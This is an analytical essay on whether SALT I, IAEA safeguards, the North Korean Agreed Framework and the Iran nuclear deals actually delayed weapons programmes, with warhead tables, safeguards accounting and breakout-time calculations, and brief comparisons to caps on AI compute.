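By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, but the Soviet Union was still adding missiles quickly. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One, a treaty of unlimited duration, restricted missile defences. The other, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), limited offensive missiles for five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

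The 1972 agreement limited launchers, meaning underground silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Neither side could start building new silos after 1 July 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this held the United States at 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618. The agreement doesn't give a figure for silos, and historians' counts of the Soviet ones differ slightly. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union could increase its own from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added.

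Launchers were attractive to limit because satellites could count them without the other side's permission. Silos take a long time to dig and don't move. Submarines are visible in port and while shipyards fit them out. The agreement relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites and radars. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and radars or deliberately hide its own launchers. The parties also agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15%, which limited the size of the missiles inside.

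Satellite verification worked reasonably well for fixed objects. When American satellites spotted unexplained new silos in 1973, the Soviet Union replied that they were launch-control posts, and Washington eventually accepted the explanation. Critics continued to treat the episode as a possible violation, as in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. Satellites were much less useful against missiles on trucks or trains, and the negotiators left mobile launchers for later. Satellite images also could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

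### Why the negotiators left out multiple warheads

Early long-range missiles carried one nuclear warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed a missile whose final stage changes course several times in flight and releases a warhead on each new path, so one missile can strike several targets far apart. This technology, called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), was originally justified as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but it was also a cheap way to add firepower. The United States first tested it in August 1968 and deployed it two years later.

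A ban on multiple warheads was feasible for a short time. Satellites and radars could observe flight tests, and no military would rely on a complicated new weapon it had never tested. But once testing was complete, nobody could tell from a distance whether a missile carried one warhead or three. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to stop both multiple warheads and missile defences. In 1969 he warned that if negotiators left a weapon unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

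*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) uses American archives to show that the White House did not want to ban multiple warheads. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger saw them as a way to regain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Because Congress wanted a ban, Nixon and Kissinger offered one in 1970 that they expected Moscow to refuse. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet counter-offer prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, without inspectors. The United States could have kept producing a weapon it had already tested under the American version, while the Soviet version would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing.

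Kissinger later gave a more sympathetic explanation in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that multiple warheads were the only funded American programme that could counter the Soviet missile build-up, and that Moscow had ignored hints about discussing a ban. He also doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He may have been sincere, but these reasons don't explain why the White House insisted on inspections that it knew Moscow would reject. Verification was difficult, but both governments also found that difficulty convenient.

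### The same launchers with more warheads

American land-based missiles show how the limit failed to control warheads. At the end of 1969 the United States had 1,054 silos holding 1,044 warheads, because ten missiles carried emergency radio transmitters instead. By 1975 it had fitted 550 of its Minuteman missiles with three warheads each. Another 440 Minutemen and 54 older Titans still had one apiece, so the total was

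550 × 3 + 440 × 1 + 54 × 1 = 2,144 warheads

The number of silos was the same, but the number of warheads had doubled. The increase was larger at sea, where the new Poseidon missile could carry ten warheads. In 1970 the 656 submarine tubes held 656 separately aimed warheads. In 1977 the same number of tubes held 4,832, more than seven times as many. That total results if 464 tubes held Poseidons with ten warheads each and the other 192 held older missiles that count as one.

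These figures come from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. It also counts bombers, which SALT I did not limit. The next table gives its year-end totals beside the lower figures the Pentagon published for the nearest available dates: mid-1972, 1 January 1978 and 1 January 1981.

| | 1972 | 1977 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers and bombers | 2,167 | 2,092 | 2,022 |
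| American warheads | 7,601 | 10,580 | 10,608 |
| American warheads, Pentagon figure | 5,700 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Soviet missile launchers and bombers | 2,207 | 2,562 | 2,545 |
| Soviet warheads | 2,573 | 4,242 | 7,480 |
| Soviet warheads, Pentagon figure | 2,500 | Over 4,000 | 7,000 |

The American totals differ mainly because the Pentagon assumed fewer bombs per bomber. The independent count also assumes that missiles carried full loads, though Poseidons probably averaged nine warheads. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997) later raised the Soviet figure for 1977 to 4,518 and hardly changed the other two. By any of these counts, Soviet warheads nearly tripled in eight years while launchers increased by about 15%.

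### Did SALT I slow anything?

The Soviet Union did stop building launchers. Its land-based total rose from 701 in 1967 to a peak of 1,587 in 1973. But the slowdown started before the agreement. According to Norris and his colleagues, the Soviet Union added 308 launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and only 36 in 1972. Silos take a long time to build, so the number of new starts must have fallen well before the signing. Soviet leaders may have held back because they expected a deal, or they may simply have had enough launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which set out the benefits of the freeze in the month it was signed, conceded that the Soviet Union might not have planned to go above its existing numbers.

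The submarine limit is more likely to have been binding. The same brief estimated that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year, enough to reach 80 to 85 modern boats in five years. The ceiling of 62 would then have prevented at most 18 to 23 of them, or two to three years of production, and fewer if the shipyards would have slowed down anyway. Moscow could add missile tubes only by retiring older launchers, and its land-based force shrank by 189 launchers between 1975 and 1978, but most of what it retired was obsolete.

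The evidence on warheads is much less favourable. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a senior Soviet defence official to reconstruct Soviet plans. Development of the three main Soviet missiles with multiple warheads began in 1969 and 1970, before SALT I. Plans from that period called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s. Norris and his colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union had 6,270 in 1983. The programme met its original target on time, so the agreement probably didn't delay it, and Podvig thinks internal factors determined its size.

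This history also weakens the claim that SALT I caused the growth in warheads. The United States had already increased its warheads from 4,960 in 1970 to 7,601 at the end of 1972, less than three months after the agreement took effect. Both governments had chosen to put multiple warheads on their missiles while they could still build more launchers.

A more careful version of the charge is that the ceiling shifted spending to whatever it did not limit. Kissinger told senators that the agreement "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he expected the United States to win. According to an account republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the Pentagon's leaders would accept the agreement only if Congress paid for modernisation, including the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine. The military chiefs had set a similar condition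 for accepting the 1963 test ban.

That shows how the government won support for SALT I, but it explains little of the warhead growth in the 1970s. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and the new submarine didn't go on patrol until 1982. The increase in American warheads came from the Minuteman and Poseidon programs, which were under way before the signing. If the agreement diverted money, most of the resulting weapons appeared in the 1980s. The claim that SALT I only appeared to constrain is therefore too harsh for launchers, but about right for the number of targets each side could destroy.

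### Choosing what to count

The Washington negotiators limited the quality of battleships as well as their total tonnage. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but with minor exceptions it couldn't give the ship bigger guns or thicker side armour. SALT I, by contrast, expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. That permission mattered because the destructive power was in the warheads, and engineers could put up to ten of them on a missile without changing the number of launchers.

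Negotiators in 1972 counted launchers because satellites could detect them, and later found a way to include warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads. It counted every missile of a type as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of that type had done so in a test. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so neither had to look inside a deployed missile. The START I treaty of 1991 also let inspectors check missiles on site. It was the first agreement to make major cuts in both launchers and warheads, after what *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) calls the "mere freeze" of SALT. By then both sides had spent two decades building warheads that a ban on flight tests in 1969 might have prevented.

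Even a cap on launchers, a badly chosen unit, eventually limits warheads, because a missile can lift only so much weight. After the Americans had converted the planned 550 Minuteman missiles to carry multiple warheads, the number of warheads in their silos stayed at 2,144 from 1975 to 1981. A cap on AI training compute may be a weaker limit, since nobody knows where the gains from better algorithms will end.

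## Nuclear safeguards: reporting backed by inspection

The Washington treaty and SALT I capped what each country could own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and keep it peaceful, sets no caps. Countries report their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the reports. The agency calls these checks safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

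A member that obeys the treaty may enrich as much uranium and separate as much plutonium as it likes. It may even take material out of inspection to fuel submarines, provided it tells the IAEA and doesn't use the material in a weapon. Safeguards can therefore delay only governments that would otherwise break the treaty. A government that fears discovery may decide against a weapons programme, or may run one in secret plants that take longer to build. If inspectors catch it early, other governments have time to stop it. The IAEA likewise describes the purpose of safeguards as deterrence through the risk of early detection, and concedes that the deterrent effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

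### From the ledger to the inspection

A country first gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility, preferably before construction starts. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building to learn where material can enter and leave. The agency then divides the facility into accounting zones. The operator measures whatever crosses the boundary of a zone and records it in a ledger. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. The difference between the ledger and the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for":

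unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Inspectors visit around the time of this stocktaking. They compare the ledger with shipping papers and operating records, count items, measure some of them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container.

A power reactor is fairly easy to check because its fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Inspectors also measure the assemblies, because an operator could replace a removed assembly with a dummy or with a real one borrowed from another reactor for the day. A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder is much harder to check, because every measurement has some error.

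Rules on AI training compute still rely on reports alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the figures developers supply.

### Significant quantities and timely warning

To plan their visits, inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter and how soon they would have to notice. The agency calls the amount that would matter a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

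How soon inspectors must detect a theft depends on the form of the material. The table shows how long the IAEA estimates a country would need to turn each form into metal bomb parts, and how quickly the agency has traditionally aimed to detect a theft.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
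| The same, as oxide or other unused compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the agency may accept slower detection in a country where it has found no sign of hidden activity. The conversion times assume the worst case, in which the country has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute metals and finished the rest of the bomb. Few governments would be that well prepared, so the actual warning time would usually be longer.

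Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, which is longer than it takes to convert the material into metal weapon parts. A fully prepared country could finish the parts before an inspector noticed anything missing. And because safeguards don't limit stocks, a government can legally build up tonnes of separated plutonium under inspection. If it later decides to make weapons, other countries may have only weeks to respond.

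### What accounting cannot detect

A plant with about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when a plant of this type balances its plutonium accounts, which in this case is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is a standard deviation, so even if nobody takes anything, the accounts will be off by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

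Suppose inspectors raise the alarm only when the apparent loss is so large that measurement error alone would produce it one year in twenty. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If someone removes 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

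Balancing the books every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. If the error shrank in proportion to the amount handled, it would fall to about 6.7 kg, and removing 8 kg at once would trigger an alarm about a third of the time. But with the same 5% rule applied every month, inspectors would also have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A thief who spread the 8 kg over a year, taking two thirds of a kilogram a month, would still be almost impossible to detect.

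Accounting can't show that all the material is there, so other checks have to show that nobody could have removed it. Inspectors check the pipes and exits against the plant's design, watch the exits with cameras and radiation detectors, and seal stores that nobody should open. Some instruments measure material continuously and send the data to the agency. Japan and the IAEA also run a joint laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). A paper published by NPPP (2014), a nuclear proliferation research project at the University of Texas, nevertheless found considerable doubt that the agency could detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material in time, even at the few such plants already running.

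### Iraq and North Korea

Inspectors can use these checks only at places they know about. Iraq belonged to the NPT and opened its declared nuclear sites to inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a large weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a first test.

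The short estimates of how long Iraq needed to build a bomb also show a problem with safeguarding declared material. Iraq's secret enrichment plants had produced very little, so its fastest route to a bomb was to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. It started a crash plan to do this after invading Kuwait in August 1990, but the war interrupted it. Inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year, so Iraq might have had several months before anyone noticed that it was missing.

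Safeguards may still have slowed Iraq's weapons programme. Its hidden plants were an expensive form of substitution. Iraq spent much of the 1980s on enrichment methods it could conceal, but by the end of the decade it had not produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb with them. Poor management and the long war with Iran also held the programme back, so it is unknown how much of the delay secrecy caused.

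In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors exposed the false declaration through their own measurements. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, but could not show how much plutonium it had kept. The warning therefore came only after North Korea had made the material, though well before its first nuclear test in 2006. The dispute led to the production freeze of 1994.

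The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* lists these two cases, and South Africa's admission that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, as the reasons the agency sought more powers.

### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked that declared material was where the country said it was. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board affirmed that they must also check that the declaration was complete, meaning that the country had no hidden material or plants. The IAEA could do some of this with its existing powers but needed each country's consent for the rest, so in 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements.

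A country with an Additional Protocol has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples, because enrichment and plutonium separation leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the aim as a more complete picture of a country's nuclear programme. A government that wants to hide a bomb programme must now also hide its uranium supply and equipment, or invent an innocent explanation that fits everything else it has reported. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judge that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective.

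By June 2026, 140 countries had both an additional protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection agreement under the NPT, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. The IAEA (2025) reported that another six countries with other kinds of agreement had protocols in mid-2025. The protocol is voluntary, and 47 countries had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil opposes making the protocol a standard part of safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

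The agency does not give assurance as soon as a country signs a protocol. It has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use in 75 countries, and it is still evaluating another 63 that have the necessary agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Countries in the first group can receive fewer routine checks at some facilities, which gives governments a practical reason to cooperate.

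Safeguards have a mixed record of finding secret programmes. CSIS names five countries that pursued nuclear weapons covertly while in the NPT: Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. North Korea is the only one where inspectors' measurements were the first to expose a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret facilities in 2002. Libya admitted its programme in 2003. The IAEA largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors were more useful once they knew where to look. They documented much of Iran's programme after 2002 and verified the dismantling of Iraq's and Libya's.

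Discovering a violation quickly delays a weapons program only if someone acts on the discovery, and the agency can't impose penalties. Wasil and colleagues explain that its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. That gave other governments far more warning than any of the agency's detection goals call for, but they still failed to prevent the test.

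### Did the treaty slow the spread of weapons?

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them in 1963, when he said this, and nine have them now, although dozens could afford to build them. Supporters of the NPT point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. But Kennedy's fear was only a forecast, and many governments may not have wanted a bomb.

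Sceptics argue that the treaty mostly reveals which countries didn't want nuclear weapons. A government with no plans for weapons loses little by joining and gets help with nuclear energy. Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* found evidence of this kind of self-selection in treaties creating regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Among the 109 countries eligible to join, those with more reason to seek nuclear weapons, such as countries involved in military conflict, were less likely to ratify.

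This makes a simple comparison of members and non-members misleading. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviewed 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had mixed or no significant results. So few countries have built weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result. Secrecy also means that historians often disagree about when a programme began or ended.

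In the most careful study, from 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the effect of self-selection by comparing treaty members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying in a given year and were similar on other measures. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year if it was outside the treaty and a 1.14% chance if it was inside.

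Hidden motives could still explain some of the gap. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and only strongly motivated governments ever pursued weapons, each with a 20% chance of doing so in a given year. Self-selection alone would produce the study's figures if about 33% of non-members and about 6% of members were strongly motivated. That is a large difference to remain after matching, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that only a large hidden factor could reverse their finding. But governments have good reason to hide an interest in nuclear weapons, and CSIS concludes that the causal question may never have a statistical answer.

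Some historical evidence suggests that self-selection isn't the whole explanation. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that hadn't ratified the NPT, and some reluctant governments then joined. The treaty can also constrain a later government that would never have signed it, because expelling the inspectors would alert other countries to its plans. But it is hard to credit inspection alone, because threats to cut off supplies, pressure from allies and fear of sanctions also played a part, and the 2016 study measures treaty membership rather than the effect of inspections.

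The treaty and its safeguards therefore probably reduced the number of countries that tried to build a bomb. How long they delayed the countries that did try is much less certain, because the statistical estimates measure the chance that a country pursues weapons in a given year, not how long a programme takes once it becomes secret.

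## Freezes on nuclear production in North Korea and Iran

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea and the deals that six powers reached with Iran in 2013 and 2015 went further than safeguards by restricting production itself. Reactors and enrichment centrifuges work at roughly known rates, so we can estimate how much production these agreements prevented and how much delay they caused.

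### North Korea's frozen reactors

In the spring of 1994, North Korean engineers removed about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained roughly 25 kg of plutonium, enough for "possibly five or six nuclear weapons" (Alvarez 2020). Alvarez, an American official, recalls that the United States and North Korea had been preparing for war over North Korea's efforts to extract plutonium from used fuel. He later went to Yongbyon to help stop the work.

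The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to leave the small reactor idle, stop building two much larger ones and close the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the buildings, and American technicians helped pack the fuel rods into cans, which the inspectors sealed. In return, North Korea would get two modern power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first of them was ready (Congressional Research Service, 2002). An international consortium, KEDO, was responsible for delivering the reactors and oil, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

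The freeze was easy to verify because satellites can detect the heat from a running reactor and inspectors were already on site. But it covered only future production. North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before 1992. Inspections might have settled the amount, but the agreement let North Korea put them off until construction of the first new reactor was well advanced.

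### A second route to the bomb

North Korea then began working on uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor. American intelligence concluded in 2002 that the effort was about two years old and North Korea had been seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials since 2001. American diplomats raised the matter in Pyongyang that October and said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* reports that the CIA judged an enrichment plant would give the country a substitute for its frozen plutonium work.

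This is a clear case of substitution, but it was slow. In November 2002 the plant was still at least three years from operating, and North Korea didn't show outsiders a working one until 2010.

The plutonium freeze collapsed much faster. *Did North Korea Cheat?* recounts that the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November 2002, and that North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors and separating plutonium again. It restarted the small reactor in early 2003. By 2004 American officials thought North Korea had processed most or all of the stored rods and might have made six to eight bombs from them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

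### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The small reactor could produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year. Without the freeze, North Korea could have had this much new plutonium by the end of 2002:

25 kg in the old rods + 8 years × 6 kg = 73 kg

That is enough for 14 bombs at 5 kg each, the figure *Beyond the Agreed Framework*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, uses, or nine at the IAEA's more cautious 8 kg. These are upper estimates, since an old reactor would not have run smoothly for eight years.

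The two unfinished reactors make a larger difference but are harder to judge. American intelligence estimated that together they would produce about 275 kg of plutonium a year, nearly four times the total above. But in 1994 they still needed years of construction and North Korea's economy was collapsing, so it might never have finished them even without the freeze. It didn't finish them after the freeze ended either, which may be the agreement's most lasting effect.

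North Korea could have started separating the plutonium in the rods in 1994 but waited until 2003, so the freeze fairly clearly postponed the next handful of bombs by more than eight years. There was little rebound, because the small reactor couldn't make up for the years it had stood idle. However, the freeze did not delay the first one or two bombs if North Korea already had plutonium for them, and American intelligence believed that other weapons work continued. The eight-year estimate also assumes that the United States would otherwise have let production go on. It had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, which might also have delayed production but risked a terrible war.

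Neither side used the time well. North Korea developed long-range missiles as well as its enrichment programme. The United States and its partners were supposed to complete the first power reactor by 2003 but fell years behind. The oil also became a burden, as its annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Iran's interim deal and the agreement that followed

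Iran's fastest route to a bomb was uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Iran raised the percentage with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast. By late 2013 it had more than 10,000 of them running and about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). It would have needed two to three months to make enough material for one bomb, a period known as its breakout time.

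In November 2013 Iran agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal was explicitly interim and was initially set to last six months. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20%, diluted or converted the 20% enriched gas it already had, and installed no more centrifuges. In exchange it got limited relief from sanctions. The parties extended the deal until a fuller agreement took effect on 16 January 2016.

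Iran kept the main terms, though it tested the limit on its stock of low-enriched uranium gas. The stock was supposed to stay below about 7.5 tons, with any excess converted to oxide. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that no agency report since the deal had shown the stock below that level. He called this a "creep-out" strategy.

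The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, required deeper cuts. The table lists its main limits, most of which appear in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*.

| | Before the 2015 agreement | Under the agreement | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 9,000 to 10,000 | 5,060, all first-generation | 10 years |
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, all first-generation | 10 years |
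| Highest enrichment level | 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched gas | 7.5 to 8 tons | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Separating plutonium | No plant | Forbidden | 15 years |

### How to calculate breakout time

A centrifuge splits uranium into a stream with more uranium-235 and a stream with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the fraction that is uranium-235:

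*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The work required to enrich uranium equals the value of the enriched product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the starting material. One bomb's worth is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its threshold for one bomb. Making it from natural uranium takes 6,900 kg of uranium and about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) if the waste contains 0.35% uranium-235.

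Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 SWU a year. The machines that the 2015 agreement allowed would therefore need

5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9) = 1.1 years

or about 13 months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also gives a year for 5,060 machines, and 6.8 months for the 9,000 that were running in October 2015.

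Uranium that a country has already enriched shortens the wait. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes two physicists who call it "stored enrichment work". The next table applies the formula to different starting materials, with the same 5,060 machines. For the enriched materials, it assumes that the waste has the same concentration of uranium-235 as natural uranium.

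| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work still to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,900 kg | 5,000 SWU | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 830 kg | 1,400 SWU | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 115 SWU | 9 days |

Enriching uranium to 20% takes over 90% of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, so the 2013 negotiators dealt with the 20% stock first. The 300 kg of uranium gas allowed by the 2015 agreement contains only about 200 kg of uranium, a quarter of the amount needed to make a bomb. Using all of it would cut the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from 13 months to 11. The Obama administration's estimate was 12 months.

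Real plants take longer than the formula implies because operators have to rearrange the centrifuges and lose some efficiency. Heinonen estimated three months for 9,000 centrifuges starting with uranium enriched to 3.5%, whereas the formula gives two.

Breakout time also includes only the production of the nuclear material. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon, which former American officials thought might take about a year. A 2020 Israeli assessment estimated six months for the material and two years for a bomb. But other governments can't use the full breakout period to respond. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks, but that confirming a concealed one could take three months or more. The calculation also leaves out any secret plant that inspectors never visit.

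### From a year to a week

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that his administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps that it announced in advance. By June 2020 it had about 1,090 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5%, and its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

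Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021, went up to 60% that April, and restricted inspections. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from Iran Watch, later estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week.

Iran therefore returned to its late-2013 position some time in 2021, so the two deals had delayed it by about seven years. That is longer than they were in force, from January 2014, when Iran began the interim measures, to May 2019, when it started breaking the limits. A pure freeze can't delay a programme by more than its own length, but these deals also made Iran dismantle machines and give up uranium, which took time to replace.

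The figure depends on what Iran would have done otherwise. It might have continued to expand in 2014, in which case the delay was longer, or stopped on its own just short of a bomb's worth of 20% uranium. Israel or the United States might also have attacked earlier. Progress toward later milestones rebounded because Iran came back with better centrifuges.

### Did the expiry dates only postpone the problem?

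Critics of the 2015 agreement objected that Iran could obey it and still end up close to a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) described plans that would let Iran make more centrifuges after eight years and build up its advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13. President Obama said in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after year 13.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran would in effect have a weapons capability once its breakout time fell to four weeks. With the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium gas still in force, Iran would need about 54,000 SWU a year to reach that point. This would take between 11,000 and 18,000 advanced centrifuges like the IR-2m, of which Iran had about 1,000 in 2015, or fewer if it perfected its newest designs. The staggered expiry dates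 therefore offered some protection after the first ten years, but most of it would have disappeared in January 2031, when the limits on stock and enrichment level ended.

The reply is that the Iran deal was meant to postpone. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020) reports that American negotiators were instructed to lengthen breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. Iran was very unlikely to accept permanent limits on technology that other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may use freely. Ten years would also have given both sides time to negotiate a successor agreement, and Iran might by then have had a government that wanted one.

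The defenders have the better argument here. The critics feared that Iran's breakout time would fall to weeks around 2030. It fell that far years earlier, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had stopped complying, but before any limit on Iran's centrifuges or uranium stock had expired. But the expiry dates made the agreement easier to attack in Washington, where opponents could say that the United States was making concessions in return for limits that would soon end.

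The complaint about research was stronger, because the agreement let Iran go on testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates the IR-2m and IR-4 at 3 to 5 SWU a year, compared with about 1 for the IR-1, so a thousand of them can replace several thousand old machines. Iran Watch attributes much of Iran's later speed to such models. A cap on the number of machines therefore works only for a while if the machines keep improving, and a cap on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness.

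### Restraints that are easy to undo

A government that doubts the other side will keep its word wants to be able to reverse its concessions. North Korea kept its fuel rods, reactor and separation plant, and all three were ready for use when the oil shipments stopped. Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. The Arms Control Association interprets Iran's gradual breaches in 2019 and 2020 as pressure on the other parties to provide the sanctions relief they had promised, with each step reversible if they did.

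Other concessions were harder to reverse. Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. It could replace the uranium only by repeating years of enrichment work or by using better centrifuges. Its engineers, however, kept the knowledge they had gained.

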